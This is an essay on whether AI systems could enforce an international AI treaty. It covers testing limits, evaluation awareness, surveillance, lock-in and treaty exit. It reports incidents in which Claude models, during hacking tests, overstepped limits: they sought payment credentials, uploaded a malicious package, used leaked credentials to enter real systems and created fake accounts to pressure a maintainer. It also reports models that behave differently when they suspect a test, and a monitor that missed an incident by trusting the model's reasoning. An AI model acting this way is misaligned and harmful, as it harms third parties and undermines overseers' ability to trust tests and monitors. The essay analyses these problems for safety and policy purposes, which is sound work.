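Good test results support a statistical claim. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, an inspector can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one case in 1,000. An enforcer that made 10,000 decisions could still get ten badly wrong. That bound holds only if the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will face and the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on both conditions.

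### The situations nobody tested

The attack by Opus 4.7 was one of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during Anthropic's hacking tests. The most serious involved Claude Mythos 5, which was asked to retrieve hidden data from a practice target. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The model needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it found a free email service and opened an account at PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It uploaded a malicious package, which 15 systems installed. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a real security company's database.

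Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this and in July described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that account in September after rerunning the episode from various points with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not much change the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the earlier context were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

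Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults, but its pre-release checks found nothing this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. Running the old tests thousands more times would therefore not have revealed the problem.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, during tests in which it had deliberately left internet access on. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that no real-world harm resulted.

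The institute's researchers then recreated the test in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was particularly bad.

These incidents do not show AI systems plotting against anyone. Anthropic assessed four of them in September and found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. The models were running without the safeguards that protect its released products. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, but policing a treaty would not be ordinary use. An AI enforcer searching a hostile government's networks for hidden data centers would do much the same work as these models did, with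 ambiguous evidence and sometimes no permitted way to finish the job.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognizes that it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. In 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended), according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

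Anthropic tried to measure how often its models act on the possibility that they are being tested by having an investigator with interpretability tools examine transcripts of its audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the investigator found internal evidence connecting awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes these figures and objects that the company barely estimates how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

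That missing estimate matters a great deal. Anthropic's guidelines ask Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and if it always did, its suspicions wouldn't affect the results. But if only the tests it doesn't suspect are informative, and it suspected 96 percent of the 3,000 tests above, only 120 would count. The inspector could then rule out only failure rates above 2.5 percent, rather than those above 0.1 percent.

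METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had already raised this concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's assessment (METR, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

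The August report argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. It cites the models' limited ability to act covertly, tests of their behavior, experience with earlier models, and safeguards that would limit the damage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than their training or the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

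This is a particular problem for a joint enforcer. Current models are fairly safe because they lack the capabilities an AI would need to hold superpowers to a treaty, so METR's main reason for reassurance would not apply to the enforcer. METR's review was also fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it removed nothing. A rival government would be unlikely to accept those terms, and even an inspector with full access would have to use the same immature methods.

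The methods may also be becoming less effective. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing and monitoring AI systems might become harder. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening in new models, some faster than expected.

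### Looking inside and proving

If tests can't cover every situation, inspectors could try to understand the mechanism that produces a model's behavior. Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 is a useful measure of progress because few inspectors will ever have better conditions. The company had the weights, the training data, a complete record of the incident and the ability to rerun it at will. Its analysis of the model's internals "weakly suggested" that some of what the model wrote was inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state. The company could not find a single root cause in the training. If a developer can't firmly establish what its own model believed during a past incident, foreign inspectors are unlikely to establish what a model will do in a future crisis.

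Formal proof would give much more certainty, but it requires a mathematical definition of the forbidden behavior. It is hard to see how to write one for "do not infiltrate the other side's power grid," because whether an action breaks that rule depends on facts about the world and on what lawyers mean by infiltration.

A more practical approach is to prove things about an AI's actions instead of the AI itself, as the proof-carrying contracts described earlier do. A simple gate could block any order to disable a data center unless both governments had signed it, and engineers could verify the gate without understanding the model behind it. But the gate couldn't check whether the model had correctly identified the data center as illegal, and either government could block its own punishment by refusing to sign.

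### What the optimists can reply

*Freeing Thucydides* suggests that rivals could train the enforcer together. If both sides agreed on the data, the code and the random starting numbers, and each could repeat the training and get identical weights, neither could secretly alter the result afterward. That would remove much of the danger of planted behavior, although one side might still slip something into the shared data. No rival governments are known to have tried joint training. It also wouldn't prevent behavior that nobody planted. Anthropic, for example, controlled the training of Mythos 5 and did not want it to attack strangers.

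Another reply is to rely on several systems built independently. Suppose two AIs must both approve a penalty, and each wrongly approves one in 10 percent of doubtful cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1 percent of those cases. If half of each system's errors come from a weakness they share, both will be wrong in about 5 percent. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar failures across companies, which suggests that shared weaknesses are common, perhaps because developers use similar methods. Requiring agreement also makes the enforcer more likely to let real breaches go unpunished. If each system misses 10 percent of real breaches, and their misses are independent, the pair will fail to penalize 19 percent of them.

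Anthropic has partly tested this idea by checking whether its monitors, some of which are AI systems, would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A second AI therefore provides less protection if it relies on the first one's explanation. The tests also used known incidents, which are easier to catch than new ones.

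Stronger AI may also produce better tools for checking AI, and there is some evidence for this. Anthropic's first search for incidents, in which AI agents looked through roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. People could not have read that many transcripts. But finding a break-in in a transcript is much easier than predicting one, and nobody has shown that AI tools can predict break-ins by a system more capable than themselves.

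Newer models do behave better. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) judges most current models to be fairly well aligned but remains very worried about later ones.

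The last reply is that governments need only a better prospect than they would have without a deal, not certainty. No experiment on a model could settle that comparison. In the example used earlier, a government should accept an enforcer as long as the chance that it would hand everything to the rival is below 40 percent. That is a generous limit, and nothing in the 2026 evidence shows that a carefully built system would exceed it. But a lasting agreement gives the system many years to fail. A 1 percent chance of such a failure each year adds up to about 40 percent over 50 years, although a late failure would do less harm than an early one.

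Governments would also need some way to estimate the chance. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. She thinks it is difficult to put a confident limit on the risk even over months. A government willing to accept a 10 percent risk might have no good way to tell it from a 40 percent risk.

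How much assurance a government needs also depends on what it lets the AI do. If an AI inspector only reports suspected breaches, people can check its evidence before anyone acts, and they can replace it if it proves unreliable. An armed AI enforcer that nobody can switch off would have to be trustworthy from its first day, even in situations its builders never thought to test.

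## Does enforcement require surveillance of everyone?

Critics argue that a system meant to catch every breach of a treaty will end up watching every place where a breach could happen, eventually including people's homes. An AI that inspected every large data center would still miss a forbidden model trained in a basement. If that model were just as dangerous as one trained in a data center, inspectors would have to look in basements too.

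### The vulnerable world argument

The best-known argument for accepting surveillance of everyone is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but a black ball would destroy the civilization that drew it. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, anyone could have destroyed a city, and governments could not have stopped people from getting the materials.

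Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and the world can't reliably solve coordination problems that involve vital security interests. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

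Punishment can't deter people who don't mind dying. Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Reducing their number would help little. Suppose the number of such people needed to cause a catastrophe is somewhere between one and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving their number would then cut the risk by only about 7.5 percent.

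Police would therefore have to stop these people before they acted. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon," everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. Every country would have to take part, because a country that refused, even to protect a constitutional right to privacy, would endanger all the others.

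*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want a global catastrophe and that continued technological development is not inevitable. The first point is weak if one person could cause the catastrophe. The second is stronger, because Bostrom himself favors slowing the most dangerous lines of research, though he doubts this would be enough.

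False alarms are a more practical problem. If the tags wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each year, they would flag eight million innocent people, or about 1,000 for every real plotter. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities were destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even meeting that ratio would require wrongly flagging only one person in 10,000 each year.

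Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" argues that only mass surveillance combined with effective global governance would give general protection against "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them. He told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance." He doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers, which include despots who can never be overthrown and a public too cautious to say anything unpopular.

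Bostrom's case for watching everyone applies mainly to dangers that individuals can create. He is unsure whether domestic surveillance would help when the danger comes from rival states. It might make treaties easier to verify, but stronger control over their populations has also helped states fight bloodier wars. An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI therefore doesn't require watching everyone, as long as only large organizations can break it.

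### From data centers to basements

At present, inspectors could concentrate on a few large facilities owned by companies and governments, which have much less claim to privacy than a person at home. But the amount of computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 5 × 10^23 in three years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an earlier estimate of threefold a year. The table shows how many H100 chips a developer would need to train the same model in 100 days at each rate, if the chips ran nonstop at full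 speed. Real training is less efficient and would need more chips.

| Years from now | Operations needed (sixfold fall) | H100s needed (sixfold fall) | H100s needed (threefold fall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 11,700 | 11,700 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 325 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 54 | 430 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 9 | 140 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 2 | 48 |

The first run needs a building that satellites can find. At the sixfold rate, it would fit in half a shipping container after three years, and after five it would need only two chips, which cost about $60,000 at 2025 prices. The run would drop below the ban threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty (10^24 operations) after about two and a half years, and below the treaty's registration limit (16 H100s) in less than four. At the threefold rate, these drops would take about four and six years, respectively.

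A treaty that kept its limits fixed would therefore allow increasingly dangerous models. If it lowered them to keep up, inspectors would have to check thousands of sites, then ordinary businesses, and finally anyone with a powerful computer. A limit on training operations also misses some improvements. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* warns that training models to reason can make them much more capable with relatively little computing, so a model could stay far below a limit and still do what the limit was meant to prevent.

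Fixed limits also cover more legitimate work as developers build larger models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Inspectors would have to approve a growing number of large projects while also looking for smaller ones.

It is uncertain how fast the computing needed to reach a given AI capability will fall. One LessWrong post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, estimates that it falls 16- to 60-fold a year. A reply objects that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of computing to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models could match those easily, so the result is weak evidence of progress among the most efficient models.

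There is also evidence that small projects benefit much less from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many of the gains appear only at large scale. Frontier developers have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers have improved at closer to the pace of hardware, which gives about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year. If the number of chips needed for the run in the table fell only that fast, a secret project would still need about 5,300 of them after three years, instead of 54.

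That would give inspectors much more time, but a treaty might itself remove the advantage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to use more and more computing. If a treaty capped the size of training runs, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that work on small machines.

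The research ban in Scher and colleagues' treaty would slow the fall, but it would also shift some surveillance from machines to people, because a researcher can develop an algorithm with a notebook and a modest computer. Plan A avoids some of this problem because it is temporary.

People could also prepare for a dangerous technology instead of trying to keep everyone from having it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* describes hypothetical glasses that see through clothes and walls. Society could respond by getting used to nudity, lining buildings and underwear with lead, or creating an agency to inspect everyone's glasses. For AI, the equivalent of lead lining might be more secure software or better defenses against disease. This works only where defense is feasible, and Bostrom worries that for some inventions it won't be.

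### What surveillance does to politics

The best evidence on what governments do with AI surveillance comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts, including 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

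Local agencies bought more of this technology after unrest. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies) raised purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Unrest attributable to the weather had a larger effect, which makes it less likely that unrest and purchases simply rose together in fast-growing cities.

Testing whether the technology then reduced unrest was harder, because the places that bought the most of it already had the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually makes unrest more likely, and found that it had less effect where the police had already bought more facial recognition. One standard deviation more of the technology cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, or by about half where agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

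AI purchases by bodies such as schools and hospitals had no clear effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run or more modern local governments. The evidence for the one-quarter figure is moderate, because it is significant only at the 10 percent level in the simplest version of the analysis. The evidence is stronger for facial recognition and cameras together.

Police departments also hired fewer officers after buying the technology, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. This matters because a government that needs many people to watch the population depends on their cooperation. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, relied on hundreds of thousands of employees and part-time informants, any of whom might have refused an order or warned a friend.

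Buying surveillance technology also helped the companies that supplied it. Within two years of their first security contract after unrest, they had produced about 49 percent more software, much of it for commercial customers, and were about three times as likely to begin exporting. Beraja and colleagues think this could produce a lasting cycle in which AI strengthens an autocracy and the autocracy's purchases advance AI.

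The study doesn't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. It also concerns a government that bought the technology for political control, so it can't show that a democracy would misuse a system built to enforce a treaty. It does show that fairly simple AI, well behind today's, could already make protest less likely. A treaty that required all governments to watch their whole populations would give every government, including the worst, that capability.

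### What a society loses when nobody can break a rule

Legal objections to perfect enforcement apply even to a well-meaning government. One is that lawmakers write rules expecting officials to use judgment. A police officer can let off a driver who is speeding to the hospital, a prosecutor can drop a case and a jury can acquit. Lawmakers also set penalties expecting enforcement to be imperfect. If the police catch one offense in 100, a $200 fine costs offenders an average of $2 per offense. With perfect detection, the average would rise to $200 unless lawmakers lowered the fine. But reliable detection would also allow much milder punishments, which Bostrom counts among its benefits.

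Automatic enforcement is a bigger threat to open civil disobedience than detection alone. Rosa Parks broke the law openly in 1955 when she refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, and her arrest set off the Montgomery bus boycott. Better detection would have made no difference, since she wasn't hiding. But a system that prevented the offense, or stopped people from organizing the boycott, would have left little for the public to see or argue about.

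Secrecy matters more for people trying out a way of life that the law forbids. Texas could prosecute men for having sex with each other until the Supreme Court struck down its law in 2003. By then, many Americans knew gay couples and had changed their minds about them. That could hardly have happened if the police had detected and punished every offense. A society that enforces its rules perfectly has fewer ways to discover which of them are wrong.

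Privacy has costs too. William Simon argues in Boston Review that fear of surveillance has led many people to adopt an implausibly broad and rigid idea of privacy. He points out that liberals once worried that a preoccupation with privacy could leave people lonely, and that "eyes on the street" can be reassuring.

These objections are much weaker against a ban on training a few dangerous models than against enforcing every law. Few societies would learn much from letting people experiment with weapons of mass destruction. Bostrom likewise wants only enough power to suppress what a very large majority strongly opposes. The case for enforcing such a narrow ban then depends on whether a system that can monitor everything would continue to be used only for that purpose.

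### Who decides what the machine looks for

Software could in principle search everyone's data for one forbidden activity and reveal nothing else. The computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum proposed a small version of this for the police. If someone robbed banks in three towns, detectives would normally collect the records of every phone used near each bank, and so learn a great deal about thousands of innocent people. Cryptography could instead let them see only the numbers that appear in all three sets of records.

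Eric Drexler's essay *Security without Dystopia* applies structured transparency on a larger scale, to searches for terrorist plots. AI systems inside a secure boundary would examine rich data but could report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators could ask a limited number of questions, each tied to a case, and strong evidence would give them access to more information, much as a subpoena does. Several parties would have to approve sensitive steps, using separate cryptographic keys.

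The limit on questions is probably the most useful safeguard. If investigators in a country of 300 million could open only 1,000 files a year, they could look at one person in 300,000, so even investigators who abused their power couldn't watch the whole population. But the limit only restricts what people see. If the AI could freeze bank accounts or lock doors by itself, it could control millions of people without anyone opening a file.

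Under a treaty, governments would presumably decide what to search for, and they could agree to look only for something narrow, such as unregistered AI training. They would probably also decide whether to widen the search. If each government held a separate key, none could widen it alone, but they could still do so together. The US and China would each resist a search for its own military secrets, but both might welcome a search for people who leak classified documents.

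Some of the keys would therefore have to belong to people who would lose from a wider search, such as judges or opposition parties. Suppose an improper change needs approval from all five keyholders, and each has a 50 percent chance of agreeing. The change has about a 3 percent chance of passing if they decide independently, but a 50 percent chance if one leader appoints all five and they always vote together.

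It might also be hard for anyone else to notice the change. A fingerprint check could show that the approved software was running, but if that software is a neural network, no one can read a list of what it searches for. A network trained to recognize secret AI projects might also flag journalists who use encryption and meet anonymous sources, whether or not its builders intended this. If the software's instructions told it to look for "extremism," officials could change what counts as a threat without changing the software. Treaty partners would have little reason to complain about either problem, because their inspectors would be looking for breaches of the treaty, not governments' abuses of their own citizens.

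Drexler acknowledges that large systems of this kind would be complex, prone to failure and hard to trust. Bostrom considers building one in advance and leaving most of its powers unused until an emergency, since the world might have only days to respond to a black ball. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism," because a later government would only have to switch it on. He also argues that building a system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

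It is safer to verify a treaty with instruments that can't detect anything unrelated to it. An official could make an AI that already reads everyone's messages search for political pamphlets by changing its instructions, but couldn't redirect a bomb-sniffing dog so quickly. Many tools for inspecting large data centers are also hard to repurpose. A power meter outside a data center reveals very little about anyone's politics, though it can't detect two chips in someone's basement.

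## Could an enforced order still be changed?

An enforcer that could see only breaches of its treaty would still hold everyone to the whole treaty, including the parts that turned out to be mistakes. So far, political orders have always eventually changed or collapsed. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could end this pattern by making possible institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

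### How an institution could last that long

An institution first has to remember its goals. A written text can't settle questions its writers never considered, but an AI could discuss thousands of borderline cases with the founders, and later generations could start a fresh copy of it and ask what the founders' rule implies. The copies wouldn't decay, because the institution could correct errors by majority vote. If each copy had a 1 percent chance a year of an error at a given point, the yearly chance of the majority being wrong there would be about 3 in 10,000 with three copies and about 1 in 80 million with nine. Storing the copies on different continents would protect them from local disasters.

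The institution must also act on its goals. Today's institutions have to rely on people, who have other desires, but AGI could do all the work. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to give such an AI the intended goals. They think a dominant institution would find this problem easier, because it would need only human-level AI. It could also ban competing AI systems, which would let it check its own with methods that take a lot of time and resources.

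Finally, an enforced order can last only if nobody can overthrow the institution that enforces it. If most of the world's economic and military powers gave the institution overwhelming force, its loyal AIs could outnumber any opponents. Even a disaster that blocked sunlight for years would not stop machines that ran on nuclear power. The main exception is an alien civilization, which might be just as strong.

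Such an institution would escape most of what has destabilized past governments. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Human rulers die and their successors change course, whereas AIs need not age. Aging may matter less than it seems, though, since one analysis found that the average dictator would last only four years longer without it. New technology can spread new values, as the printing press helped to spread Protestantism, but no invention would help a weak faction much against a sufficiently dominant coalition. Coups need soldiers to join in or stand aside, which loyal AI soldiers would not do.

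Finnveden and colleagues claim only that all this is feasible. They don't claim that it is likely, or that it would be possible as soon as AGI arrives. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution without being able to change its goals later. They also think a stable order need not leave its people powerless, because it could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting.

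Their term "lock-in" covers any important feature of the world whose long-term future has become much more predictable. That includes a society that has thought hard about its values and is unlikely to change its mind. Entrenchment is narrower, since it means the people living under an order can no longer change it.

### Would the AI's goals stay fixed?

Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that the institution could store its goals and defend itself than that the AIs would stay faithful. If an AI kept its goals in a separate file, copying the file accurately would preserve them. But an AI's values might be spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, and new experience could alter them. A treaty enforcer would encounter weapons and organizations that did not exist when the parties signed, and its understanding of words like "weapon" might change as it learned.

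A majority vote among copies of an AI corrects random drift, but not a change that affects most copies in the same way. If a new argument persuaded 90 percent of them, the vote would give the wrong result. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests frequently resetting the AIs to a tested state, giving several copies the same evidence in different orders, and having less-informed copies question better-informed ones. If some idea still caused trouble, the institution could keep its AIs away from it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

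With all these options, the authors think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost any internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, partly because a completely stagnant civilization could achieve it. Rival powers would probably not sign a treaty that required such stagnation.

The proposed tests also assume that the testers are at least as capable as the AI and can build situations it doesn't recognize as tests. Current models already suspect in many tests that they are being tested, though an institution with decades to work on the problem might design much better ones. The economist Robin Hanson, objecting to a similar argument by the philosopher William MacAskill, doubted that immortality would be enough to keep anyone's values stable and thought MacAskill underestimated the dangers of central power.

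Accidental drift in an enforcer's goals would not solve the problem of entrenchment anyway, because people would then live under a different order that they still could not change.

### Why a revisable promise is worth less

*AGI and Lock-in* also suggests that nations could solve their commitment problems with a joint AI enforcer. But whatever makes such a commitment believable also makes it hard to correct.

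In Powell's example of a rising state, the declining state attacks because fighting now is worth 0.48 of the whole to it, while letting its rival reopen the terms next year would leave it only 0.44. An enforcer that permanently guaranteed the declining state half would prevent the war.

The rising state would gain too, since fighting now is worth only 0.32 to it. But under a permanent settlement it could never get more than 0.52, however strong it became, because its rival would rather fight than accept less than 0.48. The agreement would preserve the balance of power that existed when they signed it, along with any mistakes, such as a ban on a technology that later proved harmless.

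But the promise doesn't have to last forever to prevent the war. The enforcer could guarantee an even split for a fixed term, after which the rising state takes the 0.56 share it can then demand. If the declining government values each year at 90 percent of the one before, 11 years is enough. At 95 percent it needs 22 years, and at 99 percent it needs 110. Governments that care most about the distant future would therefore be the hardest to satisfy with a temporary deal.

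### What happens to constitutions that are hard to change

National constitutions face a similar choice, and most don't last long. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutions adopted since 1789. They lasted 17 years on average. Half had ended within 18 years, and only 19 percent were expected to last 50. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) similarly finds that half last more than 19 years.

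Constitutions that were easier to amend survived much longer. Elkins and colleagues estimated how easily each constitution's rules allowed amendments, after accounting for other pressures for change. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 percent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

Their explanation is that a leader who dislikes a constitutional limit can either change it legally or discard the whole document. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from reelection in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937. Later presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got amendments that let them run again, and their constitutions survived. This is an awkward model for treaty designers, because those constitutions survived without their original limits on reelection.

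The effect of the written rules is also less certain than those percentages suggest. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) found that a country's "amendment culture", measured by how often it had amended its previous constitution, predicted constitutional change better than its amendment rule did. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016), a review of this work, adds that two other scholars severely criticized the earlier study's methods, and that different measures of how hard a constitution is to amend agree poorly.

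A rule can fail to have its intended effect, as in the review's example from Greece. Greece requires an election between the two parliamentary stages of a constitutional amendment. This was meant to give the people a larger role, but in practice Greeks vote on other issues.

Norway's constitution is a common example of useful flexibility. It turned 200 in 2014, when only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had ever reached 100, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). Ginsburg and Melton attributed its long life to the ease of changing it.

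Rigid constitutions tend not to last long because people can discard them. Of the 792 constitutions in the study, governments had replaced 518 and suspended another 82. But an armed AI enforcer could prevent that, so a rigid order might last longer than a flexible one. People would go on living under rules that, judging by the past, they would often have replaced within two decades.

### How states leave treaties

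Governments rarely sign a treaty without some way out. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, a chapter of *The Continent of International Law*, found that 70 percent of a random sample of agreements let members withdraw. Nineteen percent had an escape clause, which lets a member set aside some obligations without leaving. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. More than 80 percent of the economic agreements had an end date, as did just over half of the environmental ones.

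*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) describes a trade-off that an AI treaty also faces. An easy exit persuades more states to join, and may let them promise more, because they can leave if the treaty turns out badly. But members that expect others to leave have less reason to invest in complying. Arms-control treaties usually allow a state to withdraw if the state itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its "supreme interests."

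States don't often use their rights to leave treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Only 3.5 percent of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had ever lost a member this way. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* found more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, and states left security agreements less often than economic ones. Good Authority reports 488 exits from international organizations between 1914 and 2022, with no recent increase. These totals count all exits equally, but the American exit from the ABM Treaty mattered far more than most.

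A long notice period gives a country time to change its mind. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement's rules delayed the exit until November 2020. A new president brought the country back 107 days after the exit, but Trump took the country out again in January 2026. An AI treaty would need a notice period long enough for the other parties to restart their own programs, with inspections continuing throughout.

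Forbidding exit has not reliably stopped states from leaving. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the UN Charter has no exit clause. It came back within a few years, as the Soviet Union and its allies did after leaving the World Health Organization. Helfer suggests that banning exit may not be the best way to promote cooperation.

With a joint AI enforcer, a state could have the opposite problem, a legal right to leave but no ability to use it. Once it had given up its weapons and moved its computing to chips that run only treaty-compliant AI, it could leave only if the enforcer allowed it.

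### Four ways to leave room for change

Treaty designers could try several approaches to keeping an agreement both credible and open to revision. These approaches differ in who could still block a change and whether those outside the bargain, such as citizens and smaller countries, would have any say.

| Design | Who could block change | Voice for people outside the bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment by all parties | Any party, including one that benefits from a mistake | None, unless a party chooses to consult them |
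| Expiry date | No single party could keep the old terms in force, but any could refuse to renew them | Only through the governments in power at renewal |
| Limits on hard power alone | Whoever controls the enforcer, but only on rules about force | Whatever their own political system gives them on everything else |
| Divided control of the enforcer | Any group of keyholders large enough to withhold approval | Only if some keyholders represent them |

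**Amendment by all parties** is the most credible of these, because no state can lose a protection without agreeing to it. Unanimous agreement is much easier to reach with few parties. If each party has an independent 80 percent chance of supporting a sensible change, two parties will both agree 64 percent of the time, but ten will all agree only 11 percent of the time. Requiring only eight of the ten to agree would raise the chance to 68 percent. But a state that feared being outvoted might refuse to join unless the treaty gave it a veto over changes to its most basic guarantees. If the parties can amend anything by agreement, they can also cancel a punishment or use the enforcer against their own citizens.

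**Expiry dates** end the old terms unless the people who want to keep them win agreement. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years, because he calculated that most adults alive at its adoption would be dead by then. Elkins and colleagues generally prefer constitutions that endure, because institutions need time to develop and citizens need time to learn what to defend. France is one of the few stable democracies to have replaced its constitution periodically.

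Expiry would be especially dangerous if the enforcer held all the weapons. The parties would have to decide who got them back, and each would want to be first to rearm. They could reduce this danger by letting the terms on trade or computing expire while keeping the ban on attacking one another.

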